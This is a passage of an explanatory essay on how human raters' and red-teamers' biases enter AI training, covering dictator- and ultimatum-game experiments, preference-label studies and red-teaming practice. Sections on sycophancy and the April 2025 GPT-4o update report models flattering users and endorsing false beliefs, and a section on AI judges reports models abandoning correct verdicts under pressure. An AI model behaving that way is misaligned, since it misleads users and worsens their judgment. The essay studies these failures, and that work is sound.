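Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested whether people who train an algorithm respond in the same way. They recruited students in Frankfurt for an online experiment. The students first searched grids of zeros and ones, so that they would feel they had earned the money. The researchers then paired them at random and made one of each pair the "dictator", economists' term for a player who alone decides how to divide money. The dictator chose 30 times between two divisions. The selfish option always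 gave the dictator at least as much as the other option did. The researchers paid out one of the 30 choices, drawn at random.

An algorithm then learned from these choices and made a 31st choice, which determined the other half of the pair's earnings. The dictators knew this from the start. The experiment varied whose choices trained the algorithm and whose money it divided. The percentages in the table cover only choices where one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver.

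| Who trained the algorithm | Dictators | Selfish choices | Weight on the receiver's payoff (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | 34 | 66.0% | 0.39 |
| The dictator and 99 earlier dictators | 29 | 80.3% | 0.25 |
| The dictator and one earlier dictator | 34 | 80.1% | 0.25 |
| The dictator alone, but for another pair | 30 | 68.5% | 0.38 |

Dictators who supplied 1% of the data chose selfishly 14 percentage points more often than those who trained their own pair's algorithm alone (p = .019). Sharing the training with one other person had the same effect (p = .010). Both differences are fairly large, at about 0.6 standard deviations, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the first runs from about 3 to 26 points.

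The last column of the table comes from a model of how much dictators cared about the receiver. For a dictator who has more than the receiver, the model is:

value of an option = (1 − β) × dictator's payoff + β × receiver's payoff

The probability of choosing an option is a sigmoid function of how much its value exceeds the other's, the same kind of formula that reward models use. A dictator with a β of 0.39 will give up one point if the receiver gains at least 1.5 points, while one with a β of 0.25 requires a gain of about three. Sharing the training therefore roughly doubled the benefit that dictators required for the same sacrifice.

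People who shared the training with one other person behaved much like those who shared it with 99. If raters respond the same way, nearly all of them already feel the full effect of sharing responsibility, so a developer who cuts a pool of raters from 100 to 10 should not expect more care. However, the groups were small, so the study could have missed a true difference of up to about nine points.

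### Payoffs or responsibility

Sharing the training also changes what a dictator can earn. Someone who supplies 1% of the data has almost no influence over the 31st choice, and might take more in the first 30 to make up for it. To test this, Klockmann and colleagues had 30 dictators train an algorithm that divided money only for another pair, so they had nothing to gain from how they trained it but were solely responsible for what it did. They chose selfishly 68.5% of the time, close to the 66% among dictators who trained for their own pair (p = .69). Klockmann and colleagues conclude that the dictators' choices depend on responsibility rather than payoffs.

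That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +15 points and so doesn't rule out an effect of payoffs as large as the main result. Comparing the dictators who trained for another pair with those who supplied 1% of the data is more informative. Neither group could do much about its own later earnings, but the first group was fully responsible for someone else's. The first group was selfish 68.5% of the time, against 80.3% for the second, and the reported standard errors imply a p of about .04. This modestly supports the conclusion about responsibility.

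Diluted responsibility was also a poor excuse in this experiment. Each dictator's data hardly affected the algorithm's decision, but dictators still had complete control over the payout from their first 30 choices, and a student would receive less from one of those choices. The screen showed what each option would give that student, so dictators could hardly have overlooked the harm. Their behavior fits motivated blindness less well than self-concept maintenance, in which people cheat as far as they can excuse it.

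People may also excuse their own selfishness by expecting it from others. Klockmann and colleagues asked dictators in three of the groups to predict what an algorithm trained by other people would choose. Dictators who expected more selfishness were more selfish themselves, though the link was not significant among those who supplied 1% of the data. The researchers suggest that people who know their choices don't matter need no further excuse. But this analysis was exploratory, and the link's strength varied so little between groups that the differences could be due to chance.

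Klockmann and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The main weakness is that each group had only 30 people. At that size, a true effect of 0.6 standard deviations would reach significance only about 63% of the time, and small studies that do reach significance tend to overstate their effects, as happened in research on moral licensing. Some of the differences were significant only at the looser 10% level after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and field of study.

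These percentages come from the 2022 working paper. The published version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, *European Economic Review*, 2025), reaches the same conclusion and also rules out effects on other pairs as the cause. It reports that the trained algorithms came to favor selfish decisions too. This confirms, at least for a simple algorithm, the last of the four premises, that a model learns the errors in its training data.

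### When trainers might suffer the consequences

Raters' choices affect people who will use the model later. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) studied whether dictators consider these people. The experiment used the same 30 choices and had 161 dictators in five groups of 30 to 34.

One group of dictators learned that their choices would also help train an algorithm to divide money for a future pair of students. Another group would also receive half of whatever the algorithm gave the future dictator. Neither group chose differently as a result. Behavior changed when a coin toss decided whether dictators would receive half of the future dictator's payoff or half of the future receiver's. These dictators more often chose the option with the larger total, even when it meant fewer points for themselves, and more often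 accepted a loss to reduce inequality.

The dictators had little selfish reason to do this, because about 90% of a dictator's expected earnings still came from what the dictator's side received. Klockmann and colleagues compare the situation to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. They suggest that being unsure of their own position encourages people to take a broader view from the start.

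Information could still matter even though some groups showed no change. If their choices varied about as much as those in the pivotality study, only a change of at least about 11 points across all 30 choices would be reliably detectable in groups of this size. The two studies also share the 34 dictators who trained an algorithm alone for their own pair, so they are not fully independent. Those dictators were unusually generous, putting some positive weight on the receiver's payoff even when the receiver was already ahead. But the 30 dictators who trained for another pair behaved much like them, so the comparison group is less likely to have been a fluke.

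By inference, telling raters how their labels are used may change little if they think only strangers will be affected. A rater whose parents ask a chatbot about their medication is more like the dictators who faced the coin toss.

### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

All of these dictators knew they were training an algorithm, so their choices can't show what difference that knowledge made. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who weren't training anything. Both groups played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both players with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

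Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half labeled as coming from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and a caption reminded them of this in each round.

In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = .01), a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. There was no difference for fair offers. Participants might simply have been investing in better offers for themselves, so the second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose AI only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about 0.69 standard deviations more than the control group did, and people training an AI for themselves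 did so by about 0.62. The two training groups did not differ significantly. Both also rejected more fair offers than the control group, mainly those of $4. (These effect sizes are calculated from the reported test statistics.)

The participants gave up money, but very little. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might care less about fairness if more money were at stake. They also suggest that participants may have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

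The webcam picture is another possible explanation, since it may have made people feel watched and the control group didn't see it. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers hoped to see a change.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift in five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers then invited participants back and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI earlier still responded differently from the control group. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, though people may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices. If raters do the same, standards they adopt on a safety project could carry over to a later project whose client wants something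 else.

### Whether the fairness is deliberate

In those experiments the AI was learning to make offers, so rejecting low ones could earn participants more later. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which the AI instead learned to respond to proposals that either the participants or other people would make in a later session. Participants who expected to make the proposals would earn the most by accepting every offer, because they would collect the money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later.

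People training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as intuition guided by social norms rather than deliberate calculation. The result is good evidence against calculated self-interest, but weaker evidence that people responded without much thought, because someone who had thought carefully and decided that an AI should refuse unfair offers would have made the same choice.

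If people's fairness in these games is intuitive, it complicates the view that people hold good values in advance but act on what they want in the moment. On that view, time pressure should make a rater's judgments worse. In these games, though, the quick reaction may have been the fair one, even though it cost money.

### How the two results fit together

Klockmann and colleagues varied the dictators' share of the training data, and all the dictators knew they were training an algorithm. Treiman and colleagues instead compared people who were training an AI with people who weren't, and gave the trainers no particular reason to think their responses would be a small part of the data. Perhaps people who know an AI will learn from their choice see it as setting a rule for the future, but see the rule as somebody else's when they share the training. If so, raters who know what their labels are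 for but supply only a small share of them would feel both effects, and it is hard to say which would be stronger.

An experiment could test this by telling only half the participants that they were training an AI, and telling half of those that they were its only source of data. If knowing about the training has an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, each comparison would need about 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need more if knowing that other people were also training the AI removed only part of the effect.

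Differences between the games may explain some of the conflict. Unfairness benefits a dictator but hurts a responder, who may reject a $2 offer out of anger as much as principle. Fairness was also cheaper for the responders, who gave up a few cents at most, while students in the pivotality study earned an average of €14.25. Treiman and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result would hold in the dictator game.

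In both the pivotality study and the second ultimatum experiment, it made little difference to how people behaved whether they were training an algorithm for themselves or for others.

### From dividing money to rating answers

People who know they are training an AI may choose what they want it to learn instead of what they would otherwise choose. A rater might prefer a blunt medical answer for herself but pick a cautious one because anyone could read it. Her label is then misleading evidence of what users like, but it may better reflect how she thinks a chatbot should behave. Users who click thumbs-up without thinking about training are more like Treiman and colleagues' control group, so their feedback could differ from raters' labels even if users and raters have the same values.

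The effect of diluted responsibility on raters is less clear, because they gain something different from acting selfishly. A selfish dictator takes money and can see exactly how much another student loses. A rater who skips a check mostly saves effort, nobody visibly loses anything, and the answer may turn out to be fine. That makes skipping a check easier to excuse than taking money, so the effect could be larger in rating work. But a rater who skips checks may also lose the job if a reviewer notices, whereas the dictators faced no penalty.

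Raters' errors might not all lean the same way either. Dictators who felt less responsible all had the same selfish option, so their choices shifted in the same direction and the algorithm learned the shift. Raters who feel less responsible may just click more carelessly, which would do lasting damage mainly if they shared a habit, such as choosing the longer or more confident answer.

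## Predicted and observed errors in preference labels

If raters share bad habits, their preference labels should contain the resulting errors. Bounded ethicality predicts at least four. The table gives the mechanism behind each, the closest evidence about people who judge AI outputs, and another explanation for the same labels.

| Predicted error | Mechanism | Evidence on raters | Rival explanation |
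|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency towards the sponsor's model | Motivated blindness | Indirect: annotators who liked AI left more of its errors in place | Raters and model happen to share the same taste |
| Harm underweighted against fluency | Ethical fading | Indirect: less consistent raters scored requests as less harmful, but they weren't weighing harm against fluency | Raters have different values, or their guidelines don't mention harm |
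| Preference for flattering answers | Motivated blindness | Labels favor answers that match the user's views, and people rate flattering advice more highly | People sincerely think supportive answers are better |
| Sources left unread and unchecked | Willful ignorance | Inferred from games in which about 40% of players avoided free information | Raters lack the time or the access to check |

Moral licensing is missing because the evidence on it doesn't predict a consistent error. The preference for flattering answers is the best documented of the four, but it is harder to show that people who choose them are falling short of their own standards.

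### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recounts that they also analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. The labels therefore contribute to sycophancy.

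A more recent paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments on answers that endorse what a user has done, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, without knowing about that judgment. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not.

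Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly a third of a standard deviation (calculated from the reported interval). If ratings like these decided a comparison between two answers, the flattering one would win about 59% of the time.

The flattering replies also made people's judgment worse. In the live chats, these replies left participants 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", so many seem not to have noticed the flattery.

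That fits motivated blindness, since people have an interest in believing they behaved well. But the flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less information that might change their minds. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so they can't rule out that participants disliked being criticized more than they enjoyed being flattered.

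Each of these participants judged a single reply or conversation giving advice about their own real or imagined behavior. A rater, by contrast, usually reads an answer to a stranger's question and has less reason to want the stranger to be in the right. The finding therefore applies most directly to users who click thumbs up in their own chats.

Training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when a user states a false belief and the reward model gives higher scores to answers that endorse it. If all the endorsing answers score the same amount higher than the corrective ones, their result simplifies to:

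share after training = p × e^(βd) / (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that endorsed the belief before training, d is how much higher they score than the others, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose 30% of answers endorse the belief and score 0.4 higher. With β at 1, the share rises to 39%. With β at 5, it rises to 76%, although the raters' bias is the same in both cases. If the model almost never endorsed false beliefs before training, training has little to amplify.

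Real scores vary within each group, so even if corrective answers score higher on average, a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can dominate when training optimizes strongly for score. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often had a score advantage, and that this advantage changed the models' behavior in every setup they tried.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

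On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

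The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Going by the company's account, nobody has published a test that isolates the effect of the clicks.

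Before the release, some of the experienced staff who chat with each new OpenAI model said that this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI chose these results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

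The decision resembles ethical fading, since it replaced the question of how the model treated people with one about how much they liked it. It could also have been an ordinary misjudgment, with managers trusting good numbers over a vague impression. OpenAI's account, written a week later, doesn't show what the people involved were thinking. The users had no sponsor to please, and nobody asked them whether they wanted a chatbot that would tell them when they were wrong.

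### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

Raters may give unreliable explanations when asked why they prefer an answer. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using choice blindness, a method in which researchers secretly replace a person's choice and see whether the person objects. In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

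Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed an answer labeled as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of these 200 cases, so they missed 91% of the swaps. The objections came from 11 people.

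The justifications make the result look less extreme:

| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Gave vague reasons that could fit either | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the rejected answer in only about a fifth of cases. One had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. In a third of cases, people described their original choice and may hardly have looked at the text on the page. Nine participants never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet.

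The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work and the system would have recorded each participant's original click. The pairs were also hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

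The experiment shows that a confident explanation is weak evidence of why someone chose an answer. This supports the claim that people can misunderstand their own judgments, but the experiment didn't involve ethics. The participants had nothing to gain by missing the swaps, and the rejected answers weren't necessarily harmful.

### Fifteen AI judges

Replacing raters with AI judges would not solve the problem. Wu had 15 models from eight companies judge 200 pairs of answers each, then calmly told them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

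The models could reject the claim by rereading their earlier replies, which were still in the conversation. When those replies contained a choice but no reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time, and one did better without its reasons, so the jump to over 50% highlighted in the paper's abstract is not typical.

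Pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched to the other answer 91% of the time, excluding two models left out because of a coding error. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are weaker than the best ones available now, so these rates may be out of date. A judge might face such pressure if it discusses its verdict with a developer, but not if it only gives a single verdict.

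### How many wrong labels it takes

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Using Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 labeled pairs, Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and repeated the training several times. Wu then tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs, whose labels were unaltered.

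The reward signal here is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Wu estimates that for the smaller model it halves when 16% of labels are wrong, and for the larger one when 33% are. Pairwise accuracy, or how often the model scores the chosen answer higher, hardly changed at first. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, and reached chance only at 50%.

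This is mostly what one would expect, since random errors shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it, as in the earlier example with 20% of labels flipped. If a share p of careful labels favors the better answer and a share s of all labels then flips, the new share is:

p′ = 50% + (1 − 2s) × (p − 50%)

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores halves when about 25% of labels are wrong if the answers are nearly equal, and when about 19% are wrong if nine in ten careful labels favor the same answer. One of Wu's two estimates is below both values, and the other is above both.

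A weaker signal still leads to worse answers being selected. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the answer it scored highest. A separate reward model, trained on the original labels, then scored the selected answers. These scores fell as the share of wrong labels rose, and at 50% the selected answers were no better than random ones, which was inevitable because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Each model's own scores for the answers it selected still rose as the number of answers to choose from grew. This was also inevitable, since the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two, but it means that a developer who watches only those scores won't see the problem.

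The effect of the errors also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, but either only on close calls, where the two answers had similar scores, or only on easy pairs. Errors on close calls nearly destroyed the reward signal in both kinds of model, while errors on easy pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model after errors on close calls, and 23% after errors on easy pairs.

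If this result holds up, it is bad news for developers, because raters are most likely to make errors on close calls. But it is surprising, since one would expect errors on easy pairs to do more harm. Flipping every label on an easy pair might turn 90% support for the better answer into 10%, while doing the same to a close call might turn 55% into 45%. Wu doesn't explain how the experiment measured closeness in enough detail to resolve this, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the result.

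Wu simulated all these errors rather than taking them from the 50 participants, and left the test labels unchanged. In practice, the same raters usually produce both the training and test labels. If they all favor flattering answers, a reward model that learns this bias will score well on the test. Shared errors can therefore be harder to detect than the random ones in this experiment.

### Inconsistent raters and harm

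Some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, build on a 1960s finding that survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They looked for this behavior in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

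Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 32%. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time.

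Their results on harm are more relevant to bounded ethicality. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points lower for harm, on average, than the more consistent half. The less consistent raters leaned towards leniency, whereas random errors would have raised scores as often as they lowered them.

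The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts the average rating by over 13 points. Its appendix supports smaller effects. In repeated draws of five raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two figures. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

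Even these effects may be larger than they would be in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests. They aimed to take 64% from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift is enough to change the verdict.

It is also doubtful whether the lenient raters were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's scores. But requests on the same theme could differ greatly in how harmful they were. A rater who gave 90 to a request for self-harm methods and 10 to a question about warning signs would look less consistent, and have a lower average, than one who gave 90 to every request that mentioned self-harm. The link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come partly from raters who read more carefully.

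The comparison of reworded requests avoids this problem, but it covers only three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent. On those pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. This is good evidence that wording affects judgments of harm, but not that it makes them more lenient.

### Other reasons for wrong labels

Bounded ethicality is only one of several possible explanations for these errors. The simplest alternative is that raters don't know enough. Someone who has never studied reactors may not realize that two technical requests would have the same result, and a rater without access to a medical journal can't check a claim about one of its articles. Labels also depend on whether the question is about the facts or about a rule, even when people can see the relevant facts, as the experiments with dress codes and school meals showed.

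Raters also have different values. In the *PluriHarms* data, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. But the personal traits in the study explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the requests.

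*Diverging Preferences* sorts the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into four broad classes: unclear tasks, differences in style, refusals to answer, and errors. Only the last involves a mistake, so disagreement alone is not evidence of one.

Haste is harder to rule out. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies remained among raters who had passed attention checks, but a person can pass such a check and still skim a long answer. Haste can also produce shared errors if hurried raters use the same shortcut. Of the predicted errors, haste best explains the failure to check sources, since a rater with three minutes per task may have no time to open a link.

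Stress might explain a preference for flattering answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that prolonged strain may change what raters reward, for example by leading them to favor answers that offer strong, immediate emotional validation. Raters could have this bias without any stake in the outcome. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data yet.

### What would single out bounded ethicality

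Wrong labels alone can't distinguish between these causes, but an experiment could. Take the rater who believes in warning people about drug interactions. A researcher could ask her directly whether certain answers contain the warning. In her ordinary work, she would compare similar answers while the researcher randomly varied who appeared to be paying, or whether the guidelines stressed safety or brevity. Some weeks later she would judge the same pairs again with plenty of time and no such pull. The explanations predict different results:

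| Cause of the wrong label | Can she spot the missing warning when asked? | Does the sponsor or emphasis affect her labels? | Does she choose differently on a second look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | No | No | No |
| Different values | Yes, but she considers it minor | No | No |
| Haste | Yes | Not consistently | Yes |
| No settled preference | Sometimes | Yes, but so do trivial changes in wording | Often, in either direction |
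| Deliberate self-interest | Yes | Yes | Yes, and she knows roughly how often she slipped |
| Bounded ethicality | Yes | Yes | Yes, but she underestimates how often she slipped |

(A change of emphasis can also be a legitimate instruction, so the researcher would have to tell her that safety still counts.)

The final judgment has to be new, because if the researcher showed the labeler an earlier label and asked whether she stood by it, she might defend it whatever it was, as some of Wu's participants did. To distinguish bounded ethicality from deliberate self-interest, the researcher would also ask her to estimate how many of her labels had broken her own rule, much as participants in the experiments on buyers' and sellers' agents estimated their own bias. The labeler would need to be sure that she wouldn't lose her job for answering honestly.

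Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking raters for consistency misses those who apply an unintended interpretation every time. For example, a rater who always overlooks missing warnings when the guidelines stress brevity would get a perfect consistency score.

None of the label studies described here used this design. Wu measured whether people noticed a swap but not what they valued. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores with one another and with other raters' scores. Cheng and colleagues showed that people like flattering advice but didn't ask whether they would still prefer it after reflection.

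The *PluriHarms* data come closer, because Li and colleagues also gave raters questionnaires about their values and moral concerns. Researchers could check whether raters who say they care greatly about preventing harm still give certain requests low harm ratings. But knowing someone's general values doesn't establish how they think a particular request should be scored, and the study didn't vary the raters' interests or the emphasis of their instructions.

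In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain how their own background had influenced their judgments. The task encouraged workers to slow down and consider other perspectives, and led some to change their views. This would be expected if quick labels sometimes differ from people's considered standards. However, the workers could also have learned something new or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and the qualitative study wasn't designed to separate these possibilities.

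## Predicted and observed errors in red-teaming

A rater judges answers that the developer has picked, so even a careless judgment leaves a label that somebody can check. Red-teamers also decide where to look for faults, when to stop looking and how serious each fault is. If a tester never asks a chatbot about insulin doses, no record shows that it would have recommended a dangerous one.

The share of a model's faults that reach the developer is roughly a product:

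share reported = share searched for × share recognized × share reported as serious

A tester who manages 80% at each step reports only about half of the faults.

Hiring more testers helps if they overlook different harms. Suppose ten testers each have an independent 30% chance of examining a given harm. The chance that at least one of them does is 97%. If they share an error, such as all working from a list that omits this harm, the chance is zero.

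Deciding when to stop is also a judgment. If a tester makes 100 attempts of one kind and the model never fails, she can say with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than about 3% of such attempts. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the limit drops to about 0.3%. Both limits apply only to the kind of attempt she made.

### Who pays the testers and who may publish

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users among red-teamers, and notes that non-disclosure agreements often hide their work. Some companies also offer bounties to outsiders who report faults. Independent researchers can test a public model without an invitation, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that they risk losing access or facing legal threats. The table shows typical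 arrangements.

| Tester | Who pays | Who decides what to publish | What the tester gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The developer | The developer | Good relations with colleagues and managers |
| Contractor or outside firm | Usually the developer | The contract | Another contract |
| Crowd worker | The developer, through a platform | The developer | Finishing tasks quickly |
| Bounty hunter | The developer, for each accepted fault | The bounty program's rules | Many faults, or serious ones |
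| Independent researcher | A university, a funder or nobody | The researcher | Striking results, and continued access |

### What each mechanism predicts

Motivated blindness predicts that red-teamers will search more narrowly and rate faults as less severe when the sponsor wants to release the model. A contractor who hopes for more work might keep testing for harms the developer has already dealt with, and might call a new fault "moderate" because a "critical" rating would delay the launch. Severity ratings seem especially vulnerable, since the forensic experts' bias was larger on the more subjective measure.

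But a red-teamer who sees herself as the model's opponent may be quick to find faults, whoever pays her. The agents who valued companies favored their own side even when paid a flat fee, and a red-teamer's side is the attacker's. The prediction of leniency is therefore strongest for testers who identify with the product, such as employees who are friends with the people who built it.

Ethical fading predicts that testers who treat attacks as a game will think less about the harm those attacks could cause. The terms "red team" and "blue team" encourage this by presenting the work as a contest between attackers and defenders. If every successful attack scores one point, getting a model to tell a tasteless joke counts as much as getting it to give advice that could kill someone, and is probably easier.

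Moral licensing would make a tester careless after an important find. Evidence from people other than testers suggests roughly no effect, except perhaps when someone is watching. The effect would also be hard to detect in testing records, because success is partly luck, so the attempt after a success will usually go worse even if the tester tries just as hard. A study would have to measure her effort, such as how long she persists, rather than her results.

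### When managers want the defenders to win

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another, who had tested weather software, said his managers at first liked his team's fake disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity. They later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop, after the team had exposed a flaw that the defenders could not repair.

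These accounts are direct evidence that sponsors sometimes want fewer findings, but not of motivated blindness in testers, who saw both the faults and the pressure. Their managers may have been blind to the danger, or may have understood it and put the launch first. Either could also be true of the managers who released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts.

Timing adds to the pressure. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming as starting after the software had been built, and four as starting just before release, when a serious flaw costs the most to fix. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers have had the same problem, often receiving only the final version of a model shortly before its public release.

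The interviewees were recruited through social media and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year of experience. They may not represent red-teamers in China, let alone elsewhere.

### Searches that follow a list

Ren and colleagues also found that some testers searched narrowly in ways that can be explained without self-interest. One interviewee checked whether a social media bot would use certain banned words, and said his team never discussed anything beyond its assigned list. A government project gave another tester four to five thousand sensitive terms. A third thought that knowing how colleagues had trained a model made testers less creative, because they looked for faults where the training suggested they would find them.

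An early exercise at Anthropic avoided such lists but still had gaps. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowd workers to make a chatbot say harmful things. They suggested a few topics but let the workers choose. Among the 38,961 attempts, the researchers found none to obtain harmful code, although the model had learned some programming. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attempts, so the search depended heavily on the habits of a few people.

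Instructions can alter results even when the tester has nothing to gain. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then had an AI do the testing while they varied only its instructions. They adapted five real sets of instructions written for people and used them to produce 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined harm explicitly did worse.

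With only five original sets of instructions, we can't easily separate the effect of a definition from everything else that came with it. People may also respond differently from an AI. Still, an AI tester has no job to protect, so motivated blindness can't explain the differences. When the sponsor writes the instructions, even a fully independent tester can inherit the sponsor's blind spots.

### Disagreement about what counts as a success

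Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how well the tester succeeded in each of 1,000 attempts, on a scale from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Whose ratings | Five-point scale | Success or failure only |
|---|---|---|
| The tester and three reviewers | 0.32 | 0.49 |
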